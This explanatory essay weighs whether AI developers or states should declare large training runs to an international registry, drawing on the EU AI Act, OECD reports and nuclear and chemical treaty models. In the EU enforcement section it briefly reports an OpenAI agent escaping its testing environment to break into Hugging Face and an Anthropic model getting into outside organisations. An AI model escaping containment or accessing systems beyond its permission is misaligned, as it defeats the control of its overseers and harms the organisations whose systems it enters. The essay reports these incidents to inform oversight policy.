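# Who should report large AI training runs to an international body: companies or states

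## What a training-run declaration is and the routes it could take

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a very large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run is the computation that produces those weights or substantially changes them. The biggest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months, and few companies can afford one.

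Researchers and scientific advisers to the United Nations have discussed reporting such runs to an international body, ideally before they start. Proposals differ on who should report. The developer (the company or public body that decides on and directs the run) could report directly to the international body. Or it could report to its own government, which would then declare all the runs it is responsible for, much as states already declare nuclear material and chemical plants. In a third design, both the developer and the government would report to the international body.

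No binding worldwide registry of training runs exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes international notification of training runs as a model "currently under discussion". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory tests of the most advanced models and for a possible international oversight body. For now, there are national and regional laws and some promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to share with "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish.

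### How to measure a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning for particular uses may come after.

Regulators express "large" in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total for a run measures how much computation it used. For most language models a short formula comes close enough:

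computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

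The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This model is small by current standards, and a developer has to notify the Commission only above 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much.

A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips capable of 300 trillion operations a second, which at half that speed comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The two methods matter for the choice of route because different parties can use them. Only the developer knows the parameters and tokens, but the compute provider (the company that owns or operates the data centre)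 knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it can get a rough figure without learning anything about the model.

Neither method determines what to count. The Commission wants the total to cover everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and most artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the computation behind all 100. It may leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the smaller one. It reports the total to two significant figures, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. An international registry would need its own counting rules. Otherwise the same run could be above the reporting threshold in one country and below it in another.

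Governments have also set different reporting thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports to the US government for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, note that the order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

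Computation is an imperfect trigger for a declaration, whatever the threshold. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026 because a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

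### What goes into a declaration

A hypothetical developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which by the formula needs 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. What would the developer's declaration have to include?

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the fullest list of what a declaration could contain. The developer would state when training should begin and end, how much computation it expects to use, and the location, total capacity and owner of the computing cluster. It would describe the training data, for example whether they include biological sequences, and say how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model might approach a danger level that the company has set for itself. It would also set out its safety measures: how it will watch for surprises during training, how it protects the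 site and the weights from theft, and which outside testers it has hired and how many weeks they will get. Kolt and colleagues would add the tasks and fields for which the developer intends the model.

Belfield argues that this is not much of a burden. That seems right, at least for the basic fields, because a company about to spend heavily on a run already knows where, when and on what it will spend. But Belfield accepts that companies may regard nearly all of these fields as commercially sensitive.

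Several of the fields can also be checked against one another. On 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type the Commission uses in one of its examples, running at half their top speed, the invented run would take about eight weeks. If the developer declared that cluster and a run of three weeks, an official would have reason to question the declaration. Belfield suggests the same kind of check across dates, computation, data and expected capability, since researchers have found fairly regular relations between them. Such a check catches careless filings, but a developer that lies consistently would pass it.

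### Notice, report, permission and verification

A declaration can come before or after the training run. The Commission asks developers to estimate their computation before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it falls short, they must keep monitoring in case the total later passes the threshold. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would enter a model after training but before its public release, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

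Advance notice gives governments time to prepare. Testers can clear their schedules and security agencies can help protect the site. But every number in the notice is a forecast. A report filed after training can contain the actual figures, but by then somebody may have stolen the model or the company may have started using it internally. A registry could ask for both.

If the only duty is to make either kind of declaration, a developer can file and start training without waiting for permission. Some proposals go further. Under one scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers would submit a safety case, a structured argument that their plans are acceptably safe, and an international body would approve or reject it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual national path from notice to compulsory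 risk assessment to prior approval. The choice of route gets harder as the requirements move toward approval, because a body that can stop a run needs much more legal authority than one that keeps a list.

Declaring a training run is also different from verifying it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and it says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) separates the two tasks. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide up their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures.

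Verification has two parts, which nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the rules cover. If the developer declares 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but uses twice that, the declaration is incorrect. If it declares the run accurately but secretly carries out a second one at another site, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

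In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem the same way. To check declared uses of computing power, a verifier confirms that the models came from the process the developer described and that test results are genuine. To rule out undeclared uses, it has to account for what every known data centre is doing and establish that nobody has a hidden one. Completeness looks harder to verify, because a secret run has no declaration to check. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do both, using features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They expect that the chip-based and device-based methods will remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, and that the methods that rely on people could start sooner.

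### One filing on three routes

Back to the invented run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

On the first route, direct filing, the developer sends its declaration to the international agency without going through a government. The developer has the duty to file and is liable if the filing is false. Who imposes the penalty depends on the powers states have given the agency. The European Commission, which takes filings straight from companies, can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A global agency without such a power would have to ask a government or a court to act for it. The agency holds the whole filing, but the developer's home government may have none of it unless somebody sends a copy, and a government might understandably object to that.

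The second route requires two filings. The developer reports to a national authority, the government office that collects filings, because national law requires it. The state then makes its own declaration to the agency because a treaty requires it. If the developer lies, its own government can punish it. McKernon and colleagues propose that the government fine it a share of annual turnover and, as the main means of enforcement, forbid other businesses to use unregistered models. A state that lies has broken the treaty, and the other states have to respond, since nobody can fine a government in the ordinary way. It is harder to assign blame when a state passes on a company's falsehood in good faith, because the agency cannot tell from the declaration where the error arose. The state may also be reluctant to investigate, since a finding against the company would show that its own declaration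 was false.

Under a state declaration, the national authority holds the company's full filing and the agency holds whatever the state sends on, which could be a single line or nearly everything. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the duty on states ("Each Party shall report") and requires them to hand over all the training code and data before the run begins, along with an estimate of the FLOP. A state declaration can therefore be detailed, and how much the agency learns depends on what information the declaration must include as well as on who signs it.

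The third route is dual filing. The developer and the state report the same run to the agency separately, and the agency compares the two reports. Each has its own duty to report. The developer answers for false statements to whoever can fine it, and the state answers to the other parties to the treaty. The agency holds both filings, and the national authority keeps its own file. Dual filing costs more and puts sensitive data in more places. It also works only if the two filings are independent. If the government just forwards a copy of the developer's form, the filings will match even if the form is false. Honest filings can also disagree. Under a 30% margin like the Commission's, two sincere estimates of the same run could differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

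The second filer could be a compute provider instead of a state. In the model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its "host government or a designated international body" before training, and the compute provider would check that notice before giving the developer access to the chips. The Board does not choose between the first two routes. The provider could check the notice on either route, though the check does less where the developer owns its data centre, because it would be checking itself.

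The routes part on these points:

- Legal power: whether a treaty can put a duty on a company at all, or only on the states that sign it.
- Sovereignty: whether governments would let companies on their soil report to a foreign or international office.
- Attribution: which state must declare a run when the developer, its parent company and the rented chips are in different countries.
- Government and military work: who files when the developer is a ministry, or a contractor under orders to keep quiet.
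- Inspection: who has to open the door when the agency wants to check a declaration.
- Error detection: whether a second filing exposes mistakes and lies that a single one would hide.
- Secrecy: how many offices hold a developer's plans, and which of them might leak or misuse them.

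## The case for companies filing directly

The developer knows about a training run before anybody else does. For the invented run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has most of the information a declaration requires while the run is still being planned. Kolt and colleagues argue for reporting because good oversight needs current and reliable information about the most advanced systems, and the organisations that develop them have a lot of it. Any office between the developer and the agency adds delay. Suppose the developer had two weeks from the start of training to file with its own government, and the government took another month to check the form and pass it on. The run lasts about eight weeks, so the agency would hear of it with about two weeks left.

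A government that passes filings along can also interfere with them. It might delay a filing to protect a favoured company, remove the fields that would interest a rival state, or never send it. If the company files directly, the agency gets what the company wrote. This looks like the best argument for direct filing, because an international registry exists largely to inform states that do not trust one another, and state declarations let each of them decide what the others learn about its companies. Direct filing would not remove the problem completely, since a government could still order a company in its territory to withhold information. But it would then have to involve the company in the concealment, and an employee might reveal it.

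An international office could not follow up with thousands of companies, but a high reporting threshold would keep the number of filers small. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. Some developers have several models each, so there would be fewer companies than models, and an agency could plausibly keep track of them all.

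That argument gets weaker as the threshold comes down, and most proposals for international agreements would set it lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model in the Commission's example takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, 75 times the lowest of these. At that lowest threshold, the agency would probably receive reports from universities and start-ups. The paper adds that better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given model needs, so a threshold has to move to keep covering the same capabilities.

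Companies might like filing directly because one form could replace many. A developer that sells worldwide could otherwise face a different form, threshold and counting rule in each country. But governments might keep their own forms even if an international one existed. OpenAI and Anthropic already answer questions from the EU and fill in a separate international questionnaire, and neither set of questions has replaced the other.

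Finally, direct filing covers countries that have no office for AI. If a developer trains a model in such a country, nobody there can collect its filing or write the state's declaration, but the developer can still send a form to an agency abroad. The EU has a similar arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warned that effective enforcement depends partly on member states designating national authorities and funding them properly. The Commission's own AI Office enforces the rules for the largest models, so that enforcement does not have to wait for member states to act.

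### Who has proposed it

Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for an international reporting regime for developers and compute providers at the Seoul summit in May 2024. His main reason, according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), was that it would help detect developers who spread one training run over several compute providers and countries to avoid scrutiny.

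If the invented run were split equally among five providers in five countries, each would host 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. Each provider could truthfully tell its own government that it had hosted nothing reportable. A body that received reports from all five could add the pieces together.

However, the providers would have to report work below the threshold, with enough detail about the customer for someone to link the five pieces. A developer trying to hide a run would not file, so the example supports reports from compute providers more than reports from developers. It also supports pooling reports across borders more than it supports any one route, since the agency would get the same total if five governments forwarded the same data.

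Trager acknowledged two difficulties. The providers' customers would worry about confidentiality, so Trager suggested reporting only metadata where possible (for example, how many chips a customer used and for how long) and using privacy-preserving techniques. Countries would also have national security concerns, which might require exceptions.

The call did not name the body that would receive the reports, so companies could file with an international agency or with governments that then share the information. Trager's earlier work favours states. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Staffell and Villalobos, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would therefore be a stretch to count Trager as a supporter of companies filing directly with an international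 body.

Other proposals resemble direct filing but don't clearly call for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should have their own legal obligations, but as a way to enforce rules such as the EU's and President Biden's executive order. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the internet forum LessWrong, describes an international non-profit body that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners and might offer incentives to take part. This is close to direct filing, but the register would list chips, and owning chips shows only that someone could carry out a large run. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists both an international chip registry and reports of training computation, but describes only the registry as international. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's model,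 as already noted, also leaves the reporting route open.

### The duty to notify in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains the closest thing to direct filing now in force for AI. Articles 51 to 55 cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk because they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. Euratom, the European nuclear community, has taken declarations directly from operators for much longer.

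The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the developer meets the threshold or knows that it will. The developer must include the information that shows this. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. A developer therefore cannot leave a model unreported by deciding privately that it is harmless.

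According to Recital 112 of the EU AI Act (in a copy hosted by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm), requiring notice before a model goes on sale lets the AI Office anticipate new models and start talking to their developers early. The recital adds that this matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because the Office may find it harder to enforce the rules afterward.

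The Act also lets the Commission add a model to the class if it learns that the developer should have filed but did not. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models, and since August 2026 people who work with AI developers have been able to report violations through a whistleblower tool. A developer that disagrees with the designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

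The EU AI Act's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the Union, which gives the AI Office a contact there. An American company notifies the Commission directly, without going through the US government, so governments have evidently tolerated direct filing in at least one setting.

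### What has happened since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, when the fines described earlier also took effect. It can now demand information and access to a model, and order a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can also request that a developer withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Procedural rules from 2026 require the Commission to specify how a developer must give it access, and allow it to appoint independent experts to test the model.

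The European Commission has so far preferred technical dialogues with developers, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. Developers who put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 also have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

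It is hard to say how well the duty to notify has worked. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public. The Commission says only that it has been receiving information from developers since 2025.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In March 2026 an EU official told Bertuzzi (2026), then writing for the regulatory news service MLex, that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information. The Commission had no enforcement powers at that point, so the larger developers may just have been waiting until they had to share it. A separate duty requires developers to publish a summary of the data used in training. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's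 *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that about a third of the summaries it expected had not appeared. OpenAI had published one for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers allow that the law might not require a second summary if one model is built on the other. A company might well be slow to publish summaries but prompt in filing private notices.

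The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as representative for AI developers, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

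In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. An advantage of the direct route is that the office could compel the companies to provide more without asking the US government to do it.

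The same case also exposed a gap in the Act, which exempts research. Lawyers told reporters that this exempts models still in testing. If they are right, the law is weakest during the period that is most important for a registry of training runs to cover. Developers would still have to give notice before training ends, but the Office could do less about what happened next, and a developer that trained a model purely for its own research might argue that it never had to notify anyone.

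### How far the EU example carries

The Commission's power over foreign developers comes mostly from control over access to the EU market. A company files because it wants to sell in Europe and could otherwise be fined or lose its customers there. A company that does not sell there has no duty to notify, however large its training run, and the Act excludes military models. A global agency would have no market of its own, but its member states could agree to bar unregistered models from theirs, which might work well if enough large economies joined. Governments would then impose the penalty, even though companies filed the reports.

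Staffing is a smaller but real concern. Forty people in the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is enough to read the notices for tens of models, but a global agency with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would need many more people or would have to leave most filings unread.

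The EU shows that developers can be legally required to report to an office above the level of any one state, and that such an office can question them directly. The EU does this with the backing of a court system, a budget and a large market, which took decades to build.

### The OECD's Hiroshima reports

A second example is worldwide in outlook, unlike the AI Act, but does not require companies to report. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected reports on how organisations apply the code. Each organisation fills in the questionnaire itself and submits it without going through a government, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

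*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports. The original questionnaire had 39 questions about the organisation as a whole, such as how it identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. A company can answer all of them well without revealing that it is about to start a training run.

The first round eventually brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The filers included several of the largest American developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025). In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, with separate tracks for organisations that develop models and those that only use them. It said that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it (OECD, 2026). By 19 November, 35 reports from 2026 had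 appeared on the OECD website.

That is respectable growth for a voluntary scheme, but participation is uneven. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. A preparatory school in South Korea has filed in both rounds. Meta and xAI have not filed in either, nor has any Chinese organisation. Amazon, which filed in 2025, and the French developer Mistral promised reports under the new version but had not published them by that date. A registry with gaps like these would miss some of the world's largest training runs, and nobody could hold the companies that didn't file to account.

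The reports are also hard to use. Bogen and colleagues found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages and that a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not separate the organisation's current practices from its plans. Many described safety tests, but few gave error rates or scores that would let a reader judge them. Developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller organisations, although they had more staff to write the answers.

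Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. A registry of training runs that asks for a start date, a location and a number of FLOP would leave less room for vague answers, but the answers would still need checking. The OECD does not review or verify the current reports before it publishes them, and Bogen and colleagues want filers at least to say which parts an outside auditor has examined. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, filers strongly object to any ranking of the reports because they think it could punish honesty and discourage others from reporting.

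Several organisations told the OECD that filling in the Hiroshima form had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff. However, the OECD tells filers to leave out confidential or proprietary information, and companies may put nearly every field of a training-run declaration in that category. The Hiroshima reports show that companies will report their policies to an international body when they expect some credit for it, but are poor evidence that companies would also disclose their plans.

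### The Paris Call

Companies made further voluntary promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Ten AI companies signed it, along with France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Macron's three priorities were independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers; they did not include advance notice of training runs.

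The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration is too weak, and that seems right. The signatories set no common limit on risk, so each company can decide for itself when a model is too dangerous. A promise to allow outside testing also means little if nobody has agreed on what result counts as a failure.

The list of signatories is relevant to direct filing because it shows that some American companies were willing to join an international undertaking that their own government had stayed out of. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, but the United States did not, although its Treasury secretary took part in the talks. Google and Meta did not sign either, and nothing in the Call could make them.

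## The case for declarations by states

Nobody can hold OpenAI or Mistral to the Paris Call if they change their minds. A state that joins a treaty takes on a legal duty to the other members, who can protest, impose sanctions or stop meeting their own obligations if it breaks that duty. Members of a registry founded by treaty would have legal duties to one another from the start, and the case for state declarations is that reporting large training runs should be one of them.

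Rival governments would also rather rely on each other's declarations than on a company's report. Suppose a Chinese developer sends a false report directly to the agency. The American government would raise it with Beijing, because it has few ways to pressure the company, and Beijing could reply that it had never vouched for the report, which it could not say about its own declaration. Governments are no more honest than companies, and some have lied about weapons for years. But when a state's declaration turns out to be false, the other members know which government is accountable, even if the error began with a company.

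Governments also have powers within their own borders that an international agency lacks. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply, and the Department of Commerce wrote the detailed regulations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as a precedent for AI and lists what a government could do to find AI chips on its territory. It could require owners to report them, check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who know how data centres are built, and send in the police if it suspected smuggling. These powers would turn up undeclared training runs, but they are not much use if the government itself is hiding the run.

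Finally, a single duty to declare can cover every training run a state is responsible for, whether a ministry, university or company carries it out. A filing rule written for companies would miss a run at a national laboratory unless it also covered public bodies. Nuclear treaties have used state declarations in this way for half a century.

### How a nuclear plant's figures reach the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its agreements with most countries follow a template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs such an agreement accepts checks on nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere", whether a company or a ministry owns the plant.

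The template requires each state to run a national system to account for and control nuclear material. In practice, every plant reports to a government office that keeps the records for the whole country.

Before a new plant receives any nuclear material, the state tells the IAEA what the plant does, how it is laid out, and how the operator will measure what passes through. The IAEA uses this design information to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones small enough that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves.

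Once the plant is running, the operator records each change in its stock of nuclear material under a standard code. The IAEA's reporting format (copy hosted by BRIN, Indonesia's research agency) uses RF for material from abroad and RD for material from another area in the same country. The operator sends these records to the national authority, which checks them and passes them to the IAEA as an inventory change report. The state must report within 30 days of the end of the month.

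From time to time the operator also has to stop and count what is actually there. The state reports the result, and anyone with the figures can do the sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing count

If a hypothetical plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520. If the operator counts 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Scales and samples are never exact, so a small difference is normal. The state has to explain a large difference, or a small one that always goes in the same direction.

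The IAEA checks these reports. Its 2018 agreement with the UK government lists inspections alongside design information, records, reports and the national accounting system as parts of one arrangement.

Two features of this system would not transfer well to training runs. First, reporting is too slow. The IAEA may not learn of a change on the first day of a month until about two months later, and the hypothetical run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes eight weeks, so it could be over by then. Second, the system relies on material that can be measured again. An inspector who doubts a uranium figure can reweigh the uranium, but can check the operations a cluster performed last spring only indirectly, from logs and the finished model. The closest equivalent to uranium is the chips, which stay where they are and have serial numbers.

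### How the chemical treaty does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closer model, because most of what it covers belongs to private companies that use it for ordinary commercial purposes. Under Article VI, "each State Party" must make annual declarations about the relevant chemicals and plants to the convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Companies report to a national authority, which every member must have, and the state uses their reports to make its declaration. The companies themselves have no duty to the OPCW.

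In Britain the national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect the information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Anyone who wants to make, possess or use the most toxic chemicals also needs a licence under the Act. Hong Kong and Macao have their own rules for chemical producers, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says their declarations go to the OPCW through the central government, so the agency deals with one government for three legal systems.

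What a state must declare depends on how dangerous the chemical is. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers a broad class of other chemical plants that could be converted to make weapons.

| Class | Example | Yearly amount that makes a plant declarable | Forecast due | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost any | 90 days before the year starts | 31 March after the year ends |
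| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 60 days before the year starts | 31 March |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 60 days before the year starts | 31 March |
| Other plants | Most carbon-based chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | None | 31 March |

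The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a registry can require forecasts as well as reports without becoming unmanageable. It requires forecasts only where the danger is greater, and lets thousands of ordinary plants report once a year. Biden's executive order applied the same principle when it set a lower threshold for models trained on genetic sequences.

States have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, they report national totals as well as figures for individual plants. An AI registry could likewise ask each state to report each training run and the total computation used in all of them.

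The case for state declarations is stronger when there are many sites to report. The OPCW would struggle to collect declarations from thousands of plants in dozens of languages from its office in The Hague, but national authorities do this for it. A registry of training runs would need the same help if its reporting threshold were low enough to cover a large number of runs.

### AI proposals that copy these treaties

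Several proposals would have developers report to states, which would then report to an international body. The proposals differ mostly in how much of a developer's filing the body would see.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes an agency with the same three organs as the OPCW: a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Article IV sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the agency. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, each state must report its own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction" before they start. Above 10²⁴, states must forbid training, although the council can make exceptions,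 such as for medical technology.

The hypothetical run would be illegal under this treaty because it would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 48. The European Commission's small example, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, would need the agency's consent, even though no developer would have to report it in Europe.

The state would have to give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data. If the agency did not reply to a report within 30 days, the state could treat the run as approved. But the agency could extend this period as often as it liked, and a state that thought the delay excessive could only appeal. The agency could also inspect the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

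MIRI's later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keeps the thresholds and the duty on states but drops the 30-day rule. A run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so silence would no longer count as consent. The first draft gives the governing council fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The later version starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The two countries would check compliance largely with their own intelligence services, while a technical body coordinated the work.

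The change makes sense if the main problem is distrust between the United States and China. Neither would rely on the other's declaration alone, so each would want its own people to check. But it means a French or Indian laboratory might need the consent of two foreign powers for a fairly small experiment. The paper calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass 10²² FLOP in just over a week. Many universities and start-ups could afford that. The paper accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and proposes building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust.

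The later paper also avoids the problem that computation leaves no stock to count. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster on its territory more powerful than 16 H100s and send the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. This is close to nuclear accounting, with chips in place of uranium. Inspectors could recount the chips if they doubted the figures.

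Taiwan complicates any system of state declarations. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object if it signed a treaty as one. Both MIRI drafts point to a workaround from the nuclear field. Taiwan no longer counts as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar arrangement might work for AI, but China would at least have to tolerate it.

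Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves more of the work with national governments. Developers would notify their own government before a large run. An International AI Agency would align the national rules and monitor whether each government was applying them. The agency could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, first testing models, then developing common safeguards, and later trying audits of data centres.

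Governments would join to get access to the most advanced AI chips. Under a companion treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could not import these chips unless the agency had certified its rules. Belfield thinks this ban would be easier to operate than nuclear export controls because fewer companies are involved. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

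This gives importing countries a strong reason to set up a national authority, which answers one argument for direct filing. If a country had no office to collect filings, it would have no certified rules either, and developers there would struggle to get the chips for a large run. The threat puts much less pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips, and China, which increasingly makes its own, although their declarations matter most. Belfield also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power, and accepts that the plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms change that. Kaplan's statement that some of Anthropic's leading models used less than 10²⁶ operations is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

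The plan by Trager and colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* would send the least information abroad. Their International AI Organization would certify countries whose own oversight met international standards. Other states would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the approach is based partly on the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping. The aviation body audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not supervise the airlines itself.

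Under certification, the organisation would examine whether the national authority collects filings, reads them and punishes developers who lie. It might never see a filing about a particular run, which protects commercial secrets, and it would need few staff. But certification is a poor substitute for a registry if other governments want to know that a very large run is about to start, since a country can have good rules on paper and still allow a run that worries its neighbours. Certification seems more useful alongside state declarations, to judge how far to trust the office that prepares them.

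### Late and missing reports

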